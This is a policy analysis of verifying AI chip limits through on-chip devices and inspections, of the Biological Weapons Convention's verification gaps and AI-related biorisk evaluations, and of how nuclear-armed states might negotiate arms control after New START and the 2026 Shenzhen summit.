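| Did the developer run an agreed test on the model? | Yes, if the test ran on covered chips |
| Does the country have other AI chips without the device? | No |
| Is someone running a stolen copy on other chips? | No |
| Did officers check a missile warning themselves before advising the president? | No |

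Rival governments would have to trust the device. China might suspect a hidden weakness in an American design, and Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One answer is to use two processors, one made by the US and one by China, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. India could then trust the chip without trusting either maker, as long as it believed the two weren't colluding.

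Giving each party its own processor on the chip works best with two blocs. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which a second processor might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent. If Russia and India each added one at the same price, the total would reach 20 percent. A fault in any of the four processors could also lock the chip, so each country would gain a possible way to disable the others' computers.

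Factories would need inspectors too. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a government had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one. If it had altered only one, the chance would be 0.1 percent, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model. Random testing is therefore much better at stopping a large secret training programme than at stopping a theft. It does suit an agreement among many states, because few factories make advanced chips and inspectors could check them there instead of setting up 72 separate inspection relationships.

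Chips already in use leave another gap. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, a state that has hidden 100,000 older chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could complete a run of that size in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips the run would take almost ten months, but the data centre would need only a tenth of the electricity and would be much easier to hide. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chips already in use and relying on intelligence agencies to look for undeclared ones.

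Reliable reports from chips could make a government less likely to sabotage a rival's project in the mistaken belief that it exceeds the limit. The reports would have to not reveal where the project is running, because a would-be saboteur could use that information to choose which data centre to attack.

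## Biological weapons, where there are no inspectors

Biological weapons use living organisms, or poisons that organisms produce, to cause illness or death. A great many ordinary laboratories have equipment that could help make them, whereas inspectors looking for undeclared AI chips could start at the few factories that produce those chips. The laboratory equipment also makes vaccines and food ingredients, and the buildings look like any others from space.

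There may also be no stockpile to count, because a government could destroy its stock before an inspection, keep a small sample and grow more from it later. Inspectors who found the sample would still have to judge what it was for, because researchers may study the same organism to develop a vaccine.

### What the Convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They must also give up weapons designed to deliver such agents, and destroy any such agents or weapons they already have or convert them to peaceful use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological weapons in war.

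The Biological Weapons Convention had 186 members at the end of 2024, according to the US State Department (2025). Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to it, and Israel has never signed. Since 1987 members have exchanged annual declarations about their biological activities. Just over 110 of them sent one in 2024, and nobody has the right to check whether the declarations are true.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Russia and China voted in favour; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the other ten Council members abstained.

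### Why the 2001 protocol failed

Three nuclear powers had already tried inspecting one another. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to exchange visits. Teams visited civilian sites in all three, but the governments could not agree on access to military sites, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s.

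Meanwhile the Convention's members were negotiating a protocol that would have applied to everyone who joined it. Under the 2001 draft, governments would have declared certain facilities, such as biodefence centres and high-security laboratories, and accepted occasional visits to them. A new organisation could also have investigated suspected violations at short notice.

The United States rejected the draft that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to expose cheating and would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Other governments also had objections, particularly over export controls, but the American decision ended the talks.

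Mahley had a point about the declarations, since a government with a secret weapons laboratory would leave it off the list. The short-notice investigations were a better answer to cheating because they could have reached undeclared sites. Without the protocol, a government that breaks the Convention doesn't risk such an investigation.

### Accusations and denials

The State Department assesses that two nuclear-armed states, Russia and North Korea, have offensive biological weapons programmes in violation of the Convention. It says Russia inherited its programme from the Soviet Union. It is more cautious about China, which it does not accuse of having a weapons programme now. It says that Chinese military medical institutions did research in 2024 that could have weapons uses, and that China has not shown that it dismantled an earlier programme, which lasted until at least the late 1980s.

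China says it obeys the Convention and has never had an active programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. Russia and North Korea also deny having biological weapons. Russia accuses the United States of military research at laboratories in Ukraine, while Washington says the work there is for public health.

Little of the evidence behind these claims is public. In Russia's case, the State Department points to costly renovations at a military institute that once worked on Soviet weapons, and to annual declarations that report "nothing new". That is suspicious, but researchers working on defences would also want modern laboratories. American accusations have been wrong before. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and investigators found none after the invasion.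 But the Soviet Union falsely denied for years that it had a biological weapons programme.

### How an outbreak could enter a nuclear crisis

In the spring of 2020, more than half the crew of the Charles de Gaulle, a French aircraft carrier whose planes can carry nuclear missiles, caught COVID-19, and the ship returned to port early. If this had happened during a confrontation with Russia, with a disease nobody recognised, French leaders would have had to consider whether it was an attack.

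Governments might wait years for a reliable answer about the source of an outbreak. In 1979 an outbreak killed at least 66 people near a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. In 2001 letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States, and some commentators suspected Iraq. Almost seven years later, the FBI named an American government scientist as the culprit, but he had died before prosecutors could charge him. Governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

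Suppose investigators at first think a natural outbreak is ten times as likely as an attack, then find evidence that is five times as likely after an attack as after a natural outbreak. The chance of an attack rises from 9 percent to 33 percent. If three states are equally likely to have carried it out, each has only an 11 percent chance of being responsible, even if one is the rival the government is already confronting.

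AI may help investigators narrow the search. Researchers have trained software to guess, with some success, which laboratory designed a piece of engineered DNA. But they trained it on designs that laboratories had shared openly, and a secret weapons laboratory would not have shared any.

The slow pace of an outbreak also reduces the danger. Leaders warned of incoming missiles have minutes to decide, but leaders facing a new disease can wait for more evidence and will usually still have their nuclear weapons a month later. They would feel more pressure if the disease spread among the crews who operate those weapons. If the crew due to relieve Britain's patrolling missile submarine fell ill, for example, the government might change its other military preparations to compensate, and Russia might see the changes without knowing the reason.

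Several nuclear-armed states have also left themselves room to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

| State | Position on a nuclear response to biological attack |
|---|---|
| United States | Its 2022 policy review kept nuclear weapons as a deterrent to a "narrow range" of severe non-nuclear attacks |
| Russia | Its 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to any weapon of mass destruction used against Russia or its allies |
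| China | Rules it out, because it promises no first use in any circumstances |
| France | Would defend its "vital interests", which it does not define |
| United Kingdom | May reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them if biological threats make this necessary |
| India | Its 2003 doctrine keeps the option after a major biological attack |
| Pakistan | Has published no full doctrine and does not rule out first use |
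| Israel | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Its 2022 law allows nuclear use if an attack with weapons of mass destruction has begun or seems close |

Supporters of threatening nuclear retaliation hope that it will deter a biological attack. In a 2000 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that such threats can create a "commitment trap", in which a president may feel forced to carry out the threat to protect the country's reputation, even if another response would be better. Uncertainty about the attacker makes the trap worse, because a leader could feel that pressure before knowing whom to punish. It also weakens the threat, since an attacker who expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear retaliation.

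### What AI has been shown to add

Active Site, a research organisation, published the main experiment in February 2026. Its researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks chosen to represent skills that could be misused.

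The main measure was completion of the core tasks, which about 5 percent of the AI group and about 7 percent of the other group achieved. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance. Only nine people in total completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into capable laboratory workers.

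The models have improved since, and their developers are more worried. OpenAI's February 2026 safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex places the model in the "High" category for biology as a precaution. OpenAI uses this category for models that could give novices meaningful help, and adds safeguards to them. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

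These reports cover newer models than the trial does, but they rely largely on the developers' own tests. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Safeguards on a company's own service don't apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

States with trained biologists need less help from AI than novices do. The State Department thinks China could probably use publicly available AI tools for work with weapons applications, but it doesn't say how much difference the tools would make. In a nuclear crisis, the help AI gives novices might matter more. If more small groups could cause an outbreak, investigators would have more suspects, and an innocent government would find it harder to prove it wasn't responsible.

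### Trump's proposal for AI verification

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had resisted formal verification since 2001. Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the Convention's members to use the political opening instead of analysing the details.

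The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and that his administration published no plan. In December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included the question "What exactly is AI?" DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and trace the source of an outbreak. He mentioned verification again at the end but did not connect it to AI.

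DiNanno was more ambitious in March 2026. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026), he told senators that his department was trying to make the system a reality "in the very near term", but he did not explain how it would work.

AI could compare a country's declarations with scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images. Suppose it reviewed 10,000 laboratories, two of which worked on weapons. If it found both but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, about 102 laboratories would be under suspicion. Somebody would then have to visit them, but the Convention gives nobody that right. A government that built such a system would also have trouble persuading its rivals to trust the results, because they could suspect it of choosing data to suit its accusations.

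### The working group and the 2027 conference

In 2022 the Convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and compliance and verification are among the group's seven subjects. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It failed to finish on time in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

By the end of August 2026, negotiators had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But every part is provisional until members accept the whole, and the remaining text includes disputes over trade sanctions and export controls that have divided members for decades, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia and Iran have objected to the general direction of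 the talks. The United States has questioned the references to "legally-binding" verification, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's promise to enforce the Convention.

The group scheduled its last session for 7–11 December 2026. The members' annual meeting, due the following week, was to set dates for a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could "implode" without an agreement. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. The Protocol would give governments a basis for investigating the use of biological weapons, but not for investigating their secret development.

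Even a successful session would not create inspectors. The draft proposes one body for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a further working group to develop verification measures. The group's chair wants the 2027 conference to put some of its decisions into effect immediately, because otherwise members might have to wait until the next conference in 2032.

### Tools that need fewer states

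| Tool | Who has to take part |
|---|---|
| Binding verification under the Convention | Every member has to accept it, and Israel would have to join to be covered |
| AI analysis of public information | One government or research group can do it, but rivals may reject its findings |
| DNA synthesis screening | Countries with companies that make DNA to order |
| Disease surveillance | One country can start, and neighbours make it more useful |
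| UN Secretary-General's investigations | The country where the suspected attack happened, and laboratories in several others |

Laboratories often order DNA from specialist companies, some of which screen the order and the customer before making anything dangerous. An industry group whose members do this says they account for about 80 percent of world capacity. Customers can still buy from other suppliers, so governments would do more good by requiring every company to screen than by asking the group's members to be stricter. The United States, China and European countries could achieve most of this without the other nuclear-armed states. But screening is mainly a defence against individuals and small groups, because a government can make DNA in its own laboratories.

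Shared disease surveillance could help leaders recognise a natural outbreak. If doctors had found the same illness in an uninvolved country weeks earlier, leaders would have a reason to doubt that an enemy had released it. International health rules require governments to report potentially serious outbreaks to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing them. But the system has large gaps. The United States left the organisation in January 2026, and North Korea reported no confirmed cases of COVID-19 until May 2022. Even when surveillance shows when and where people fell ill, it may not show who was responsible.

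The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate a suspected chemical or biological attack at the request of any UN member. No Security Council vote is needed, so its permanent members cannot veto an investigation, but the experts do need access from the country concerned. They have never investigated a biological attack. In 2013 they confirmed that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but their mandate did not let them say who.

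Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia, China and 16 other countries asked in October for a review of the mechanism's procedures, which date from 1989. Experts could use a review to prepare better for biological cases. But Russia or China could also use it to demand Security Council approval for each investigation, which would give the council's five permanent members a veto they now lack.

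## Getting states with different conditions into one agreement

Any country can refuse to join nuclear arms talks until another country does something first, even though none has a formal veto. The day after New START lapsed, five governments explained their terms at the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states that meets in Geneva. Most of the table's information on those five comes from AFP's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026).

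| State | What its government asks for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China takes part, and all Russian warheads count | China, Russia |
| Russia | Britain and France take part | Britain, France |
| China | The largest arsenals make deep cuts first | United States, Russia |
| United Kingdom | Talks focus on the three largest arsenals | United States, Russia, China |
| France | All nuclear-armed states reduce the risk of nuclear use | All nine |
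| India | Disarmament applies equally to every country | All nine, above all China |
| Pakistan | India accepts the same restraints, including on conventional forces | India |
| North Korea | Washington stops demanding that it disarm | United States |
| Israel | Regional peace comes before talks on banning such weapons in the Middle East | Its neighbours |

Russia's ambassador, Gennady Gatilov, defended his condition by saying that Britain and France belong to NATO, "which has declared itself a nuclear alliance", according to AFP. The British ambassador, David Riley, replied that Britain keeps only a minimum deterrent. France's request would give France a part in talks without limiting its arsenal.

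India and Pakistan disagree about which rivals an agreement should cover. After the 1998 tests, Pakistan proposed a "strategic restraint regime" for the two countries' nuclear and conventional forces. India turned it down because limits agreed with Pakistan would also have restricted its forces against China.

Kim Jong Un said in September 2025 that he could talk to the United States if it stopped insisting on denuclearisation. Accepting this condition would come close to recognising North Korea as a nuclear power, which the United States, South Korea and Japan have refused to do. Israel does not acknowledge its nuclear weapons and sets no terms for them, but talks instead about the conditions for regional peace.

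### A circle of conditions

The United States is waiting for China, China for the United States and Russia, Russia for Britain and France, and Britain for the United States, China and Russia. Pakistan is waiting for India, and India for China.

Some of these conditions are only about who attends. The United States wants China in the talks and Russia wants Britain and France there, so all five could satisfy both demands by joining at the same time. The dispute between Washington and Beijing is harder to settle because it is about order. China wants American and Russian cuts before it negotiates, and the United States won't make cuts while China is free to build more weapons. Russia's and Britain's positions conflict because Russia will come only if Britain does, and Britain thinks the talks should be about other countries.

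The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Donald Trump described China's condition to Fox News, saying China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. A television remark is weak evidence that China made this offer, but the proposed cut illustrates how one state's condition leads to another's. It would leave the United States with a stockpile of 1,700 warheads against Russia's 4,400. Washington would want Russia to cut as well, and Moscow would then bring up Britain and France.

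The United States has about 1,340 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. If China counted them, the United States could meet two-thirds of the demand without giving up any usable weapons, so China might refuse to count them.

Governments seem able to set their conditions aside when they want an agreement, and none of the three largest powers has always insisted on its own. Russia signed New START without Britain and France, and in September 2025 it offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year without them. The United States extended the treaty in 2021 without China. Chinese and American officials discussed arms control in November 2023, before any cuts, although China later dropped the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

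States can also use a condition to avoid an agreement. In *A New Strategic Reality*, Zubenko (2026) interviewed Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association about earlier attempts to involve China. In 2019, a Chinese ambassador spent an hour asking Kimball what the first Trump administration meant by "trilateral arms control", and he couldn't explain it. The next year, the American envoy put out small Chinese flags at talks China had not agreed to attend. Kimball thinks this was mostly a publicity stunt. He said in March 2026 that the United States had still made no formal proposal to China, and that Russia likewise needed to give the others a plan for including Britain and France.

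Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, is more pessimistic about China. It argues that no American offer will persuade Beijing to be open about its forces, because secrecy protects a fairly small arsenal meant only for retaliation. This is a good explanation for why China hides its mobile launchers. It is a less convincing explanation for why China would hide its warhead total, because declaring 620 warheads would not help anyone find them.

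### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their agreement. In the first three of its four numbered points, the leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to supply more refined petroleum products, and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction.

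The last two sentences cover nuclear weapons. One repeats the old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war. In the other, the three countries promise to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits or timetable and do not name the officials who would meet.

They also left out AI, although it came up that day. Putin offered to cooperate on governing it, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good. The three countries therefore have no joint commitment on AI in nuclear decisions, and Russia is not a party to the 2024 statement by the United States and China.

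#### What Xi did not say

In his published remarks, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association notes that he did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate. He may have left it out to signal flexibility, or just to be polite as the host.

Other evidence supports the second explanation. About five weeks earlier, the Chinese disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, had repeated the demand at the UN in almost the usual words, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). But he asked for "drastic and substantive reductions" by "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal", whereas in February his colleague in Geneva had spoken of "states". Although Russia has more warheads by most estimates, Li plainly meant the United States,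 since he went on to criticise its goal of having the world's most modern deterrent. If China now expects cuts from Washington alone, its condition has become harder to meet.

#### Reactions and follow-up

Kimball called the summit "made-for-television". He points out that the three leaders left out the wish to work towards a world without nuclear weapons, which the five had declared in their 2022 joint statement. The new text is therefore weaker on disarmament. But the stronger wording achieved little, since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two months later and went on to make nuclear threats.

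The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) proposed a modest test of success, which was that the leaders commit to dialogue among their experts and give clear orders to start it. They have made the commitment but have not published any orders. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

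On 20 November the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told Interfax that there were no grounds for expecting formal talks soon, either with Washington alone or with Beijing as well. As he understood it, China's position had not changed either. He called the declaration a possible starting point, but insisted that nuclear risks could not be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability. For Moscow that includes American missile defences, so even a dialogue limited to risks could stall over Golden Dome.

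Trump sounded more hopeful. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that he did not rule out mutual inspections of the three arsenals, though China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear forces. Putin said he would like to repeat the meeting. When asked about this on 23 November, a Chinese spokesman would not say whether the three countries had agreed to meet again, according to ABC Color's *China evita confirmar nuevas cumbres con EE.UU. y Rusia* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had promised only that officials would stay in touch.

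### Where they could talk

The table compares the main forums. The shares are of the nine states' usable stockpiles in January 2026.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states taking part | Share of warheads | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way talks | United States, Russia, China | 89% | China has avoided negotiating limits there |
| P5 process | The five | 95% | Rare, informal meetings of officials |
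| Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews | The five, with about 185 other states | 95% | Any member can block the final document |
| Conference on Disarmament | All nine, with 56 other states | 100% | Any member can block a decision |
| India–Pakistan talks | India, Pakistan | 4% | China is absent |

Three-way talks among the United States, Russia and China would have the fewest governments to satisfy. Kimball told Zubenko in March that China would never agree to them. The promise made in Shenzhen is some evidence that he was too pessimistic, but not strong evidence, because China promised only to discuss risks, which it has been willing to do before. Kimball would rather have the United States negotiate separately with Russia and with China. China would then not have to negotiate alongside two countries with much larger arsenals, but the United States would find it hard to agree on a numerical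 limit with Russia without knowing what China would accept.

The P5 process, a dialogue the five have held since 2010, is the smallest of these forums that meets Russia's condition, because it includes Britain and France. None of the five governments has published what they discussed at the latest meeting, held in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, so the Arms Control Today account relies on anonymous diplomats. France, which chairs the process, wanted to discuss risk reduction, a halt to making material for weapons, the test ban, and eventually a broader security framework.

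These are sensible subjects, but the officials who attend can do little more than exchange views. National leaders have never met in this format. Kimball suggests involving people with more authority. That would be a good use of the process after Shenzhen, since three of the five leaders have now promised a dialogue but have no set forum for it.

All nine nuclear-armed states, including Israel and North Korea, belong to the Conference on Disarmament. It last negotiated a treaty in 1996, the nuclear test ban, but India blocked it and supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly. Since 2009 Pakistan has held up talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, objecting that a halt would lock in India's larger stocks.

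The conference has become a place to make accusations. In August 2026 the United States and several other countries complained there that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed "standard practices" for advance notice. They apparently meant a missile China had launched from a submarine in July. China replied that their motives were "solely" political, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026). China had told the United States and others about the test beforehand, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Both sides could be right, because China gives such notice voluntarily and has no agreement with Washington on how early or detailed it should be.

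Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have a legal duty to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty's members review progress about every five years, but they failed to agree on a final document in 2015, 2022 and 2026. Even a successful review could not have bound India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

Regional talks can include those four. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, even in years when they were close to war. In talks with South Korea and four other countries, North Korea promised in 2005 to give up its weapons, but the talks broke down by 2009. The most useful regional forum for Asia might be one with China, India and Pakistan, but China has avoided nuclear talks with India, partly because they could look like recognition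 of India's nuclear status.

### Pledges that depend on each other

A state outside a treaty can sometimes remove an obstacle to it by making a promise of its own. In 1987 the Soviet Union wanted the ban on American and Soviet land-based missiles to cover 72 West German missiles with American warheads. West Germany was not part of the talks, and the United States refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, then announced that he would scrap the 72 missiles once the two superpowers had eliminated theirs. His promise met the Soviet demand, although the treaty did not mention it.

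Britain and France could do something similar for a successor to New START. Britain might promise to stay below 260 warheads, and France below, say, 340, for as long as the treaty lasted. Russia would know the largest British and French force it could face, and neither country would have to join the negotiations or admit that its weapons should be counted with America's. The promises would also lapse if Russia broke the treaty.

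If two governments each refuse to go first, they can act simultaneously. Russia refused to let the START I treaty take effect until Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet warheads, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons. Ukraine wanted security assurances in return. In Budapest on 5 December 1994, Ukraine joined the NPT, START I took effect, and the United States, Russia and Britain signed the assurances.

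States can also divide a large exchange of concessions into small ones. Suppose the United States dismantled 200 retired warheads and China then loaded no missiles into its new silos for six months. If China kept its word, the United States would dismantle another 200. The retired warheads would last for six rounds, or three years. Neither country would risk much in any one round, although China would have to show that the silos stayed empty.

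Some proposals begin with even easier steps. The European Council on Foreign Relations article suggests a launch notification agreement among the United States, Russia and China, followed by a Chinese risk reduction centre like the American and Russian ones. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to assure the Kremlin that its military alert was not aimed at Russia. Much later, the three might voluntarily keep no more than 700 missiles and bombers ready for use. Britain and France could take part in each step. They already announce their launches through the Hague Code and have far fewer than 700 missiles, so they would have to change little, and their participation might make it easier for China to join.

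### Who has to join before a treaty starts

The 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it takes effect are the countries that helped to negotiate it and had nuclear reactors at the time. The list was meant to ensure that every state capable of testing would be bound. India objected to being listed, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed the treaty.

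The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. If each state independently had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify is only 41 percent (0.98⁴⁴). A state can also change its mind while it waits for the others. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was only matching the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it.

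A treaty with a lower requirement can take effect without the states it most needs. The treaty banning nuclear weapons needed ratification by any 50 countries, so it could take effect in 2021 without any nuclear-armed members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's requirement was in between. It needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries, and took effect in 1970. France and China did not join until 1992, but the treaty was worth having for the 22 years before that.

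A treaty can also let willing states start early. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in Latin America was meant to take effect once every country in the region had ratified it, but each country could waive that requirement for itself. The first members were bound within about two years, while Argentina and Brazil were not bound until 1994.

#### How many members make restraint worthwhile

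Thomas Schelling studied the general problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Many hockey players then would have welcomed a rule requiring helmets, but few wore one while the others didn't. Schelling asked how large a group has to be before its members gain from restraint even if nobody else changes their behavior.

Suppose five states are deciding whether to freeze their arsenals. A state that freezes loses 10 points, and each of the other states gains 4. If no state freezes, they all get zero.

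| States that freeze | Result for each of them | Result for each state that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | 8 |
| 3 | −2 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | – |

A freeze benefits its members only if at least four of the five states join. A treaty that took effect only with the fourth ratification would protect the first three from freezing at a loss. But the state left outside would do better than any member, so each of the five would prefer to be the one that stays out. Thomas DiNanno accused China of doing this under New START by expanding its arsenal while the treaty limited the United States and Russia. Britain would have the same outsider's advantage if the talks it recommends succeeded.

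Members also have a stronger reason to stay in a treaty of exactly four than in a treaty of five. If one of the four left, the other three would lose by their restraint and would probably leave too, so the first to leave would end up with zero points instead of 2. In a treaty of five, one member could leave and go from 6 points to 16, because the remaining four would still find the treaty worthwhile. They would have to discourage leaving in some other way, for example by ending the treaty if anyone left.

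Nuclear arsenals are too unequal for a treaty to depend only on how many states join. The United States and Russia own 83 percent of the usable warheads, so a freeze by the four smallest nuclear powers would be worth little to anybody. A treaty would need to name the states that must join, including the United States, Russia and probably China. Each additional state on the list would add some protection, but it could also block the treaty by refusing to join.

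### When an outsider builds up

New START let either party leave on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. A treaty with more members would give more governments this choice. If each member had a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, and one departure ended the treaty, a treaty with two members would have a 36 percent chance of lasting ten years, and one with five would have an 8 percent chance. A treaty among five should therefore stay in force for the others when one member leaves, at least if that member wasn't essential.

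Members could also agree on a response that stops short of leaving. For instance, China might have the right to add one warhead for every Indian warhead above 300. If India built 350, China could add 50. Those 50 would equal a little over 1 percent of the American stockpile, so the United States could ignore them. But if the United States and Russia each claimed the same right to respond to China, 50 Indian warheads would lead to 150 more among the three members.

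India doesn't publish its total, so the members might also disagree about whether it had passed 300. A count of submarines or silos would be a better trigger, because all three can see those by satellite. The clause could also require a meeting before anyone acted on it, which would give the others time to ask India to stop.

### States that have no seat

Many governments saw the Shenzhen meeting as three large powers arranging matters that affect everyone. Putin compared it to the Yalta Conference of 1945, where the Soviet, American and British leaders settled much of Europe's future without most of the countries concerned. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz replied that "a Yalta format will not bring peace". The Korea Times also quotes Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." The Chinese spokesman denied that his country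 wanted spheres of influence.

The complaint is not very strong when it concerns the number of warheads. Two countries negotiated New START alone, and its limits made other countries safer too. A conference of 190 states would probably have agreed on less. But states without nuclear weapons do have a legal claim. They gave up the right to build them in return for the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament, and the 2026 declaration repeats the non-proliferation commitment without mentioning that promise.

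The complaint about being left out is much stronger when the talks concern the security of a state that isn't taking part. The three leaders also promised to discuss how to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In his October speech, Li Chijiang called for "strict constraint" on a country he accused of hoarding plutonium and openly advocating nuclear weapons. He didn't name it, but he was obviously talking about Japan, which has a policy of not possessing nuclear weapons. Japan could become a subject of the new dialogue without being able to answer the accusation.

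European governments similarly worry that Washington might make concessions to Moscow over Ukraine in return for a nuclear agreement. According to Portal Obronny, a badly designed agreement could also make the American promise to defend Poland less credible. Ukraine has the strongest grounds for distrust. It gave up the warheads on its territory in exchange for security assurances in 1994, and Russia, one of the three states that gave those assurances, has since invaded it twice.

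A treaty can give allies of the main parties a role without making them full members. The United States consulted its allies throughout the negotiations on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and five European countries with American missile bases signed a separate agreement to let Soviet inspectors in. If a new treaty limited missiles in East Asia, Japan and South Korea could expect at least as large a role, since the United States would need their consent to base missiles on their territory and Chinese missiles can reach their cities.
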